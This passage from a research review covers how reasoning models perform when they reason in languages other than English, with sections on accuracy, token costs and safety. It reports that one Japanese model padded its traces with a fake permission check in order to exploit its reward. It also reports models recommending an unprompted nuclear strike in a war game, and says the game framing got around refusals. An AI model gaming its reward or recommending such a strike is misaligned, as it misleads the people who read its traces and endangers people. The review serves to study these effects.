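With the accuracy reward alone, training reinforces all three correct attempts. When developers add the language reward, training reinforces only the correct Japanese attempt, and it discourages a correct answer reached in English exactly as much as a wrong answer reached in Japanese. This is one way a language reward can reduce accuracy.

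DeepSeek tested the effect of the language consistency reward by training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. Language consistency gradually got worse during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably on maths and slightly worse on coding. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer traces they can read. The company also discarded traces with mixed languages when it selected data for R1's next round of fine-tuning.

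These measures were meant to stop R1 from mixing languages, but they did not make it reason in every user's language. In the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that R1 is optimized for Chinese and English and might reason, and even answer, in English when the question is in another language.

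*LANG*, a later paper, tries to reduce the trade-off by combining a language reward with hints adapted to each language. Compared with GRPO and a language reward alone, this raised the joint score for consistency and accuracy by 24.1% on one maths benchmark and 18.7% on PolyMath, averaged over four models.

### Teaching a model to reason in Japanese

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, a July 2026 case study by Yuu Jinnai of the Japanese company CyberAgent, combines translated traces with a language reward and shows what can go wrong with both.

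Jinnai compared two starting points. One was Qwen-3-8B. The other was Swallow, a version of the same model that had gone through further pretraining on a large amount of Japanese text and then learned to follow instructions and reason in English. Training had three stages:

1. **Warm start.** Jinnai fine-tuned the model on maths and coding traces that another model had translated into Japanese. This stage was deliberately short, so that the model would learn the format without merely imitating translated English.
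2. **Permissive reward.** In the first round of GRPO, the model earned separate partial rewards for using the reasoning format, reasoning in Japanese and answering correctly.
3. **Strict reward.** In the second round, it had to give a correct answer in a precise format to earn the reward. Rewards were negative at first, then recovered as the model adapted.

The stages address the problem of equal rewards. A small model rarely meets a strict standard, so in most groups, every attempt would get the same score. Partial rewards create differences between attempts, but they were not enough on their own. Without the warm start, an average of 58% of batches had no variation in reward, with a peak of 78%. The figure stayed below 7% when the warm start was used.

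Swallow reached 100% Japanese reasoning within a few hundred steps of GRPO. With the same warm start and permissive reward, Qwen-3-8B used Japanese in only 6 of 192 traces after both 4,000 and 15,000 steps, and only when the task explicitly asked for Japanese output.

A likely reason is that GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward when it computes each attempt's advantage. If all the attempts in a group are in English, they all get the same language reward, and the subtraction cancels it out. The reward can strengthen Japanese reasoning only if the model sometimes reasons in Japanese.

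Jinnai concludes that Japanese pretraining and the language reward are both necessary. That may be true of this training recipe, but it is too strong as a general claim. Tam and colleagues got Qwen3-30B-A3B to reason in Japanese with one seed word, and fine-tuning has since done the same for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Neither model had the extra Japanese pretraining.

The finished model, CAT-Thinking, had Japanese in 100% of its traces on every benchmark, including those with English instructions. However, the test was weak because Jinnai counted a trace as Japanese if it contained even one character of hiragana, one of the Japanese scripts. An English trace that quotes a few words of a Japanese question would pass. This probably inflates the comparison models' results on Japanese questions, such as Qwen-3-8B's 34% on the Japanese version of GPQA. CAT-Thinking's result is more convincing on English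 questions, which contain no Japanese to quote, and the sample traces Jinnai published are entirely in Japanese.

CAT-Thinking, a model trained to reason in Japanese, was competitive with English-reasoning models on most English benchmarks but, surprisingly, fell behind them on the Japanese versions of GPQA and PolyMath. Jinnai suspects that the training data caused this, since most of the problems were in English even though the reasoning traces were in Japanese.

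Reasoning in Japanese did not improve the model's cultural judgement either. The table shows scores on a test of everyday Japanese morality, a morality test translated from English into Japanese, and Jubaku, which tests for cultural bias.

| Test | CAT-Thinking | Swallow | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese everyday morality | 86.7% | 88.3% | 70.8% |
| Translated English morality | 72.2% | 75.9% | 72.9% |
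| Jubaku | 85.8% | 97.9% | 92.9% |

CAT-Thinking scored below Swallow on all three tests, by 12 points on Jubaku. Jinnai attributes the loss to the training data because scores also fell on the translated test. The data were mostly maths, coding and logic, and training on them may have made the model forget some of its social judgement. Testing this explanation would require a second model trained on the same problems with English traces, to separate the effect of the reasoning language from that of the extra training.

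The limit on output length could also make the loss in accuracy from reasoning in Japanese look smaller than it is. Jinnai capped outputs at 4,096 tokens in the tests and at about the same length in training, where longer outputs were also penalized. CAT-Thinking learned to write short reasoning traces. On one biology question that both models got right, its trace was 1,646 characters long, while Qwen-3-8B's was 11,963, or very roughly 3,000 tokens. On harder questions, the limit could cut Qwen-3-8B off before it answered.

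CAT-Thinking began 643 of 758 traces (84.8%) with some version of "Am I permitted to solve this problem?" It did this on every AIME problem and on 31% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test. Jinnai hypothesizes that the model was exploiting the reward. A trace had to be at least 10 tokens long to receive any reward, and the question was an easy way to reach that length. The sentence also contains hiragana, so it would pass the test for Japanese by itself.

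In several of the published examples, CAT-Thinking then answers its own question, writing that a maths or coding problem does not fall into a forbidden or harmful category. This text probably began as padding, but it looks like a safety check, which matters for anyone who reads traces to judge a model's safety.

Results for other languages have been more encouraging. Jinnai cites work by Gurgurov and colleagues, who moved a model's reasoning into German, French, Italian and Spanish with little loss of performance. Jinnai cautions that this may not hold for languages less closely related to English.

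### Training a model to choose

The methods described so far fix one language in advance. In *x1* (April 2026), Ye, Feng and colleagues instead trained models to choose a language for each question. They tested the approach on three Qwen3 models and two R1-Distill models.

The first step is to train the model to reason in many languages. Ye and colleagues collected a model's traces on 200 questions and had the same model translate them into 30 languages. They discarded poor translations and fine-tuned the model on the rest, with a marker at the start of each trace naming its language. After training, adding a marker makes the model reason in that language, much like a prefill. They avoided using a stronger model as the translator so that any later gains would come from the choice of language and not from new knowledge.

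The second step trains the model to choose a reasoning language. For each training question, the researchers generated one reasoning trace in English and one in another language, then compared the answers. They checked whether the answers to 2,000 maths problems were correct, and had another language model score the answers to 4,413 questions about culture. They dropped ties and trained the original model on the traces that led to the better answers. In a separate exercise, they also trained it to name the best language for a question. They did all this separately for maths and culture.

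| Model | MGSM, before | MGSM, after | CulturalBench, before | CulturalBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 77.7% | 70.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.6% | 83.6% | 78.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 82.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.4% | 52.2% | 57.2% | 60.9% |

Most of the gains are small, which is unsurprising because reasoning in another language rarely beats reasoning in English in maths. With Qwen3-4B, reasoning in another language solved between 3% and 9% of MGSM maths problems that English reasoning got wrong, depending on the language. The trained models switched away from English more often in languages where the original model did badly, such as Bengali and Swahili. The net benefit of switching shrank on MGSM as the models got larger, but stayed about the same on cultural questions.

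Controlling the language of the trace does not ensure that a model answers in the language of the question. When Ye and colleagues specified the reasoning language on Swahili problems, the trained Qwen3-4B followed the instruction 99.6% of the time but wrote only 24.0% of its answers in Swahili. The trained 32-billion-parameter model wrote 64.8% in Swahili. Training had fixed the language of the reasoning, but both answer figures were close to those of the original models.

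The choice is also narrow, since each training comparison was between English and just one other language. The models learned to choose a language by training on maths and culture questions, where the better language is the one that gives the better answer. Ye and colleagues did not test which language the models would choose for a harmful request, or whether that choice would make them more likely to refuse.

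## What does reasoning in the user's language cost in accuracy?

A model may be less accurate on a Telugu question because it understands the question less well than it would in English, because it reasons less well in Telugu, or both. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) separate these effects by testing models in three conditions: English questions with English reasoning traces, translated questions with English traces, and translated questions with traces in the language of the question.

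comprehension loss = accuracy (English question, English trace) − accuracy (Telugu question, English trace)

reasoning loss = accuracy (Telugu question, English trace) − accuracy (Telugu question, Telugu trace)

For example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 English traces, and it then solved 94.6% of the MATH-500 problems in English. On the same problems in Telugu, it solved 90.2% when it reasoned in English and 30.0% when it reasoned in Telugu. Switching the problems to Telugu therefore lowered accuracy by 4.4 points (the comprehension loss), and switching the reasoning to Telugu lowered it by another 60.2 points (the reasoning loss).

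In the tests with English traces, models also wrote their answers in English, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning language. This probably had little effect on the scores, because the scored part of each answer was a number, a formula or an option letter.

### Maths and general knowledge

In 2025, Tam and colleagues measured how much accuracy four open-weight models lost by reasoning in the user's language, using the prefills described earlier to set the language of the trace. The table gives the models' average accuracy on MATH-500 and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects.

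| Language of the question | MATH-500, English trace | MATH-500, same-language trace | MMLU, English trace | MMLU, same-language trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.1% | 80.2% |
| Russian | 86.7% | 81.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Korean | 83.7% | 75.4% | 77.6% | 71.2% |
| Spanish | 88.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% | 78.7% |
| Japanese | 84.9% | 66.3% | 80.8% | 74.0% |
| Telugu | 70.0% | 46.2% | not tested | not tested |
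| Swahili | 57.4% | 25.9% | 48.8% | 35.3% |

Models were more accurate on average when they reasoned in English, whatever the language of the problem, but the gap in maths ranged from about 2 points for Chinese to over 31 for Swahili. The amount of text available in a language explains only part of this variation. Spanish is a high-resource language, yet models lost 15.5 points by reasoning in it, three times as much as in Russian. Most of the Spanish loss came from the two R1-Distill models, while QwQ-32B was one point more accurate on Spanish problems when it reasoned in Spanish.

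The choice of model matters even more in Swahili.

| Model, on Swahili questions | MATH-500, English trace | MATH-500, Swahili trace | MMLU, English trace | MMLU, Swahili trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.0% | 3.8% | 29.8% | 18.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 52.4% | 14.6% | 44.5% | 36.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 67.8% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.4% | 29.6% | 61.1% | 62.2% |

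QwQ-32B held up fairly well on Swahili maths but collapsed on Swahili MMLU, while Qwen3-30B-A3B did the opposite. If either model couldn't reason in Swahili, it should have done badly on both tests. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. QwQ-32B scored 23.8%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. These results are good evidence that forcing a model to reason in Swahili can greatly reduce its accuracy, but they are a poor guide to how much a particular model will lose on a particular task.

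Tam and colleagues also ran the maths problems with no prefill. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored almost the same as with the English prefill, as expected, since they mostly reason in English anyway. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did better when the prefill made it reason in English, rising from 61.2% to 74.6% on Japanese problems. Smaller models that switch between languages may therefore be more accurate when made to reason in English.

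Questions about culture could be an exception, since some of the relevant knowledge may be easier to reach in the local language. Tam and colleagues tested this on CulturalBench, keeping the questions in English and changing only the language of the reasoning trace. Reasoning in the local language raised average accuracy by 1.0 point in southern Europe and 2.9 points in Oceania. But the only Oceanian countries in their list of prefills are Australia and New Zealand, and the local prefill for both was "Okay", the same as the English one. The 2.9-point gain therefore appears to be a difference between two runs of the same condition, which makes the 1.0-point gain in southern Europe weak evidence that local-language reasoning helps.

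### Harder problems cost more

Qi and colleagues compared accuracy on easy and hard questions in the experiment described earlier, with 370 questions in each language. The table shows how accuracy changed when they added a prefill to the instruction to think in a given language. The prefill made models use that language more often.

| Model | MGSM (easiest) | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.6% → 21.8% | 10.5% → 6.9% | 4.8% → 2.7% |
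| R1-Distill 7B | 50.5% → 48.9% | 25.5% → 19.2% | 17.4% → 8.3% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 68.1% → 63.9% | 40.5% → 29.1% | 27.2% → 14.4% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 70.2% → 71.7% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 57.3% → 51.7% | 26.6% → 23.4% | 31.2% → 17.2% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 75.4% → 71.9% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |

The larger models lost little accuracy on grade-school maths, but every model lost at least a third of its correct answers on AIME. Qi and colleagues conclude that the loss shrinks as models grow, which is true only of the proportion of correct answers lost. On AIME, R1-Distill 32B lost a third and the 7B version about half, but Skywork-OR1 32B lost the most in percentage points.

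The averages also seem to cover every pairing of question language and requested language, including a French question with a Thai trace. When the two languages matched, R1-Distill 32B followed the language instruction on AIME in about 67% of cases, compared with the published average of 46.3%. The drop in accuracy is therefore only a rough estimate of how much accuracy a user would lose if the model reasoned in their language.

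Barua and colleagues think reasoning in the target language lowers accuracy more on hard problems because they need longer traces. With the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, switching from English to target-language reasoning lowered accuracy on AIME by 28.8 points on average. On MMLU-ProX, a multiple-choice test that needs much shorter traces, the gap was small in high- and medium-resource languages, and accuracy was higher with Chinese and French traces than with English ones. But the tests also differ in subject, so this comparison can't show that trace length is the cause.

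Tam and colleagues make a cleaner comparison, because Qwen3-30B-A3B can answer with its thinking mode on or off. With thinking off, the prefill sets the language of a short worked answer instead of a long trace. On Telugu maths problems, turning thinking on raised accuracy from 81.2% to 87.0% when the model worked in English, but only from 68.3% to 68.4% when it worked in Telugu. On Spanish problems, thinking also helped more in English (10.8 points) than in Spanish (2.6 points). On Russian problems, however, it helped at least as much in Russian (79.4% to 90.0%) as in English (82.2% to 90.6%). Long reasoning can evidently work in a language other than English, at least in one the model already uses by default.

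### Larger models and better training data

Making a model larger mainly reduces the comprehension loss. Barua and colleagues tested R1-Distill models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all built on Qwen2.5 and trained on the same traces. On AIME problems in high- and medium-resource languages, accuracy with English reasoning came close to the English baseline as the models grew, but accuracy with target-language reasoning did not. Even at 32 billion parameters, accuracy in every language other than English was no higher than the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in English, and it stayed near zero in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili.

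Two larger models were also less accurate when they reasoned in the target language. Averaged over nine languages, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B scored 65.5% on AIME with English traces and 24.7% with target-language traces. R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 52.6% and 24.2%.

Some of the measured drop in accuracy comes from the scoring rule. Barua and colleagues accepted an answer only if at least 90% of the response was in the requested language. On Japanese problems, R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 55.0% when asked to reason in English and 6.0% when asked to reason in Japanese, but only 25.3% of the responses in the Japanese condition passed the language check, because the model kept switching to Chinese. The 6.0% therefore reflects both language switching and wrong answers. Barua and colleagues read the responses that had switched and found that most were also wrong.

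Pretraining affects the reasoning loss more than model size does. Barua and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the same 20,000 English traces and tested them on MATH-500. The last two columns are averages over the nine other languages.

| Base model | English problems | Other languages, English trace | Other languages, same-language trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.2% | 80.4% | 32.3% |
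| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 92.2% | 81.4% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 94.6% | 90.4% | 62.0% |
| Gemma3-12B-PT | 76.6% | 74.4% | 39.7% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B pretrained further on more than a trillion tokens of English and Chinese maths text. This training slightly improved reasoning in English but severely damaged it in other languages. Even with Chinese traces, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 39.8%.

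Qwen3 and Gemma 3 learned from text in well over 100 languages, and both kept more of their English accuracy than the Qwen2.5 models did. Gemma 3 is much weaker than Qwen3 at English maths, but when reasoning in Swahili it solved 40.4% of Swahili problems, compared with 21.2% for Qwen3. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 also differ from the Qwen2.5 models in size and design, so the evidence that multilingual pretraining helps is weaker than the evidence from the Qwen2.5 pair that specialization hurts.

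Barua and colleagues compared two ways of obtaining reasoning traces in other languages for post-training. They either translated 1,000 English traces from DeepSeek-R1 or distilled traces by having R1 reason in the target language. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B-Base for each language and method, then tested its reasoning in the target language on MATH-500. Average accuracy was 78.3% with translated traces and 72.8% with distilled ones, compared with 33.4% after training on 1,000 English traces and 62.6% after training on 20,000.

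Training on a small amount of data in the target language greatly improves accuracy, but English reasoning remains more accurate. The same base model scored 90.4% with English reasoning after training on the 20,000 English traces. On AIME, the translated traces brought target-language reasoning to 20.8%, compared with 40.1% for English reasoning. The benefit also depends on the model. Barua and colleagues repeated the experiment on Olmo3-7B-Instruct and found that translated traces beat English ones by 16.5 points on MATH-500 but by only 1.2 on MMLU-ProX.

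Translated traces work better than distilled ones in most languages, but nobody has tested why. The advantage was largest in Chinese (24.2 points, averaged over three tests), one of the two languages R1 was optimized for. French came next, at 9.2 points, and most other languages gained between 1 and 4. In Marathi, distilled traces did better. These results don't fit the obvious explanation, that translation preserves the quality of R1's English reasoning while distillation copies its weaker reasoning in other languages. If that were the reason, the advantage should be largest in low-resource languages.

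The Marathi and Telugu translations scored lowest on an automatic quality check, so poor translation may explain the results for low-resource languages, but it doesn't explain why Chinese gained so much.

### Some languages need many more tokens

Reasoning in the user's language can also take more tokens, which makes responses slower and more expensive to generate. Barua and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model averaged 11,000 to 12,000 tokens per response on AIME problems when it reasoned in English, whatever the language of the problem. When it reasoned in the language of the problem, the average was 15,700 tokens in Chinese, 19,000 in Japanese, 23,000 in Swahili and 31,100 in Telugu. The difference was greater on the easier MMLU-ProX, where Telugu questions took 3,000 tokens with English reasoning and 26,700 with Telugu reasoning.

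One reason is that models split words in low-resource languages into more tokens. Barua and colleagues checked how much this matters by measuring response length in bytes, the units in which computers store text. In two sets of fine-tuned models, languages whose responses used more tokens tended to have lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.92. When the researchers measured length in bytes instead, the correlations weakened to −0.16 and −0.36. They conclude that differences in how models split text, rather than overthinking, cause most of the extra tokens.

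Some models also fail to stop. Barua and colleagues limited responses to 32,768 tokens, and Telugu responses averaged 31,100, so most must have reached the limit or come close. They describe traces in low-resource languages that repeat themselves endlessly. In a sample of wrong answers from R1-Distill-Llama-70B, such failures and badly formatted answers together made up 11.3% of errors when the model reasoned in the target language and 0.7% when it reasoned in English.

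A trace that runs out of tokens usually scores zero, however good its reasoning was. Part of the measured loss in accuracy may therefore come from the token limit, especially in Qi and colleagues' tests, where the limit was about half as high. Raising the limit would help a model that needs more tokens per sentence, but not one that is stuck in a loop.

French responses were shorter than English ones, at 7,700 tokens on AIME, and less accurate. The model may have checked its work less. Tam and colleagues similarly found that a Spanish prefill almost eliminated the checking steps in a smaller model's traces.

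### Translation errors inside English reasoning

In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) found that English reasoning was generally more accurate on both MGSM and GPQA, with a wider margin on GPQA. English reasoning is still open to the translation errors described earlier, and the researchers then looked at the questions it got wrong.

In one Hindi problem, Mike exchanges letters with three pen pals. Each sends him two five-page letters a week and he does the same in return, taking six minutes a page. Reasoning in Hindi, QwQ-32B calculated that he writes six letters, or 30 pages, which takes three hours. When it reasoned in English, it mistranslated the question as saying that he sends two letters in total, and answered two hours. That error can't fully explain the answer, since two letters would take only one hour. The English trace also raised the possibility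 that Mike had to write extra replies, which may explain the other hour.

Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to classify whether a translation error caused each of QwQ-32B's wrong answers. On MGSM, it attributed 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages to translation errors, compared with 30% in high-resource languages. On GPQA, the share ranged from 44% down to 33%.

These are shares of the wrong answers, not of all questions. A share of 0.77 doesn't mean that translation spoils 77% of low-resource questions. To find out how often it spoils a question, one also has to know how many answers were wrong:

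translation error rate = share of wrong answers blamed on translation × share of all answers that are wrong

The table combines Saji and colleagues' shares with invented numbers of wrong answers.

| Test | Wrong answers per 100 questions (invented) | Share blamed on translation | Translation errors per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, high-resource | 5 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| MGSM, low-resource | 15 | 0.77 | 11.6 |
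| GPQA, highest share | 40 | 0.44 | 17.6 |

In this example, translation errors make up a smaller share of all mistakes on GPQA than on low-resource MGSM, but there are more of them. Models make many other mistakes on hard science questions, which lowers the share even if they translate no better. The fall in share on MGSM, from 0.77 in low-resource languages to 0.30 in high-resource ones, is easier to interpret. Models also make fewer mistakes overall in high-resource languages, so the translation error rate should fall even more steeply than the share.

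The shares are uncertain. The judge was instructed to check whether the trace had omitted or mistranslated something in the question, but not whether this caused the wrong answer. A harmless translation error could therefore be counted as the cause of an unrelated mistake. Native speakers rechecked 150 cases in Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam and agreed with the judge on 77% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.54, usually considered moderate. The native speakers did not recheck any cases in high-resource languages.

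Even at face value, the results favour English reasoning, which still gave more correct answers in total than target-language reasoning. They also suggest that a model could be much more accurate in low-resource languages if it read the question more carefully before reasoning in English.

### Reasoning in two languages at once

Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, tried to combine the strengths of English and Korean. Their reasoning traces carry out most of the logical steps in English but keep names, quotations and key terms in Korean. This resembles the quote-and-think habit described earlier, except that they deliberately trained the model to do it.

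To make the training data, they prompted Qwen3-32B to reason in this style about Korean questions and kept only traces in which 5% to 20% of the characters were Korean. They then trained versions of two smaller models on English, Korean or mixed traces, and tested them on Korean language and culture (HAE-RAE Bench), translated competition maths (MCLM) and Korean exam questions (KMMLU-Redux).

| Model and trace language | Language and culture | Maths | Exams |
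|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, English | 50.3 | 48.1 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, Korean | 40.6 | 25.6 | 42.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, mixed | 54.9 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, English | 66.2 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, Korean | 67.2 | 31.8 | 53.4 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, mixed | 74.6 | 57.4 | 64.4 |

Korean traces roughly halved both models' maths scores. Mixed traces avoided this loss. They raised Gemma's maths score but left Kanana's about three points below its score with English traces. Mixed traces also gave the best results on language and culture, where the exact Korean wording presumably matters most. On the exams, mixed and English traces scored within a point of each other, too small a difference to be meaningful in a single run.

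Mixed reasoning therefore looks like an improved form of English reasoning. It can preserve original wording with little or no loss of accuracy, but a user who reads only Korean still couldn't follow most of the trace. Son and colleagues tested only Korean, and the method depends on a teacher model that can identify which terms are worth keeping. It could be harder to apply to Swahili or Telugu. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) also mixes languages, but as a step in training models to reason in the user's language.

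### Has the gap narrowed in 2026?

The accuracy gap has narrowed for models trained specifically to reason in the user's language. The strongest evidence is *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (May 2026), which compares models trained to reason in one non-English language with models that reason in English and finds an average gap of only 1.9% to 3.5% across five languages. The paper reduces the gap further by copying a block of middle layers from the English-reasoning model into the non-English one, which still writes its reasoning in the user's language.

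The 3-point loss is an average over several benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the 28.8-point loss on AIME has shrunk. The gap is still concentrated in benchmarks that need complex reasoning. The 3-point loss also comes from specially trained models, whereas Barua and colleagues' figure comes from pushing an existing model to reason in another language.

More training data seems to help. In April, *ReasonXL* (2026) introduced 2.5 million traces per language, compared with 1,000 in Barua and colleagues' experiment, and reported that training on them changed the reasoning language while largely preserving performance. Specialized training can still leave a model behind on some tests, as it did with Jinnai's Japanese model, described earlier.

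Results from reinforcement learning are less encouraging. In August, Dobler and colleagues reported that when they rewarded reasoning in the training language, 94.9% of traces were in that language. But English reasoning still had a 6.6-point advantage after training on several languages together, and a larger one after training on one language at a time.

Training a model to reason in other languages can also make it slightly worse when it is free to choose its reasoning language. *Native Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Low-Resource Southeast Asian Languages* (2026) reports much more robust reasoning in languages such as Tamil after such training, but slightly lower overall scores for two of its models when they could reason in any language. The paper attributes the lower scores to a change in the models' default reasoning language caused by the training.

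Good reasoning may also differ between languages. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) measured features of traces, such as their steps and flow, in four reasoning models and ten languages. Most features were associated with higher accuracy, but the strength of the association varied by language and the direction sometimes reversed. Training models to imitate English traces in every language may therefore leave some of the accuracy gap.

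There is little evidence on the newest closed models. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on multilingual maths, but with thinking off or at the lowest available setting, and its standard prompt suggested thinking in English. Its scores therefore don't measure how much accuracy these models would lose by reasoning at length in Swahili.

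## Do models handle harmful requests better when they reason in English?

In reasoning models, thinking in English has a small measured effect on safety, and whether it helps or hurts depends on the language and the model. One might expect it to help because English reasoning usually makes models more accurate and developers do most of their safety training in English. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) lists telling a model to "think in English" among the least resource-intensive defences against harmful requests in other languages.

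### Toxic prompts in seven languages

Tam and colleagues ran the most direct test in May 2025. They took 2,000 English prompts from real chatbot conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged and translated them into seven languages. The four open-weight models from their maths tests answered each prompt with a prefill that started the trace either in English or in the language of the prompt. The request was the same in both conditions, so a difference in attack success rate (ASR) should come from the trace. The table gives averages over the four models.

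| Language of the prompt | ASR, English trace | ASR, same-language trace | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.7% | 7.4% | +0.3 | 0.8 |
| Spanish | 12.3% | 13.3% | −1.0 | 1.1 |
| Russian | 11.5% | 16.1% | −4.6 | 1.1 |
| Swahili | 3.5% | 3.6% | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Japanese | 9.9% | 9.5% | +0.4 | 0.9 |
| Telugu | 0.8% | 1.6% | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| Korean | 4.6% | 3.8% | +0.8 | 0.6 |

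A negative difference means models were safer with English traces. The standard errors are rough estimates from the usual formula for two proportions, √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n), with n = 2,000. The true standard errors are probably smaller, because each figure averages four models and both conditions used the same prompts.

Across the seven languages, the average ASR was 7.2% with English traces and 7.9% with same-language traces. Without Russian, this 0.7-point difference shrinks to less than 0.1 points. The Russian difference is more than four standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be chance. The Telugu difference is just over two standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence when there are seven comparisons. The other five differences are consistent with chance.

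It is unclear why Russian stands out. Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation, because all four models mostly began their traces in Russian when given Russian maths problems. If they do the same with toxic prompts, Russian speakers get the less safe reasoning language by default, and an English prefill would help them. For Swahili and Telugu, the larger models reason in English anyway.

English reasoning also affected the models differently, which the averages don't show. Tam and colleagues report that it made QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B less safe by 1 to 3.5 points on Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Spanish prompts. Yet the four models were on average 1 point safer with English reasoning on Spanish prompts, so the two R1-Distill models must have been at least 3 points safer on average. Readers can't check this for each model because Tam and colleagues published only the four-model averages.

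The paper's summaries of this result conflict. The one in the abstract, that safety shows "language-specific behavior", fits the data best. According to the list of contributions, reasoning in languages other than English and Chinese reduces toxicity, but according to another part of the introduction, reasoning in a model's preferred language can maintain or improve safety.

The test used only toxic prompts, so it can't show whether either condition made the models refuse harmless requests. The lowest attack success rates were in Telugu and Swahili, the two languages in which the same models did worst at maths, so some of the harmless answers may not have been refusals.

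### A nuclear decision in English and Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found a much larger effect of reasoning language, which favoured Japanese over English. The experiment tests whether a model will recommend a devastating act that nobody has explicitly asked for, not how it handles the usual kind of harmful request.

Two fictional countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource. In each round, both choose a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch nuclear weapons). Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so a launch destroys Beta and wins the game with no risk of retaliation. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds, and the model, as Alpha's adviser, chose only the final move. In the prompt, Touchent told the model that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and didn't mention civilians or ethics.

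In the scenario where a launch is hardest to justify, Alpha controls 55% of the resource and Beta 10%, so Alpha will win anyway. Touchent tested nine models on 1 March 2026, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and scenario. The table shows how often five of the models launched in this scenario.

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
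| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% | 85% | 68% | 82% |

The other four (GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) launched in at least 87% of runs in every language. Japanese prompts therefore had no restraining effect on five of the nine models. They did make Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Pro 3.1 more restrained. In a scenario where Alpha was losing badly, they also reduced Claude Opus 4.6's launch rate from 90% in English to 43%. But French and Portuguese prompts raised Gemini Pro's rate from 53% to 100%, so using a language other than English does not always make models safer.

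These runs changed the language of the whole prompt. To isolate the effect of the reasoning language, Touchent then tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same scenario with an added instruction to think, reason and write all its analysis in either English or Japanese.

| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

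On the same English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With 30 runs per condition, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Changing only the language of the prompt lowered the rate from 93% to 80%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

However, the instruction changed more than the reasoning language. Without it, Sonnet launched in 40% of runs on the English prompt. When told to reason in English, which it was presumably doing already, it launched in 93%. Touchent suggests that asking for deliberate analysis in English pushes the model towards strategic calculation. The 37% launch rate with Japanese reasoning is about the same as the 40% with no instruction. The test is good evidence that Sonnet is more restrained when told to reason in Japanese than in English, but not that telling it to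 reason in Japanese makes it safer than giving no language instruction.

This also weakens the 2023 result in which ChatGPT gave fewer unsafe answers when told to think in English. That experiment compared prompts with and without the instruction, so it couldn't separate the effect of English from that of being told to think. A fair comparison would use the same instruction in both conditions and change only the language.

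Several other limits apply:

- **Hidden reasoning.** Touchent could observe only the visible output. Claude may have thought in another language before writing it. The reply format also asked for the chosen level before the written reasoning, so a model that followed this order had already committed to a move when it explained itself.
- **The game framing.** When Touchent asked directly about using nuclear weapons, several models refused to answer, particularly Sonnet. Presenting the decision as a move in an academic game got around those refusals, so the test says little about when models refuse.
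- **Translation.** Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, and its wording could have affected the other Claude models. Gemini Pro had no part in the translation but also launched less often in Japanese.

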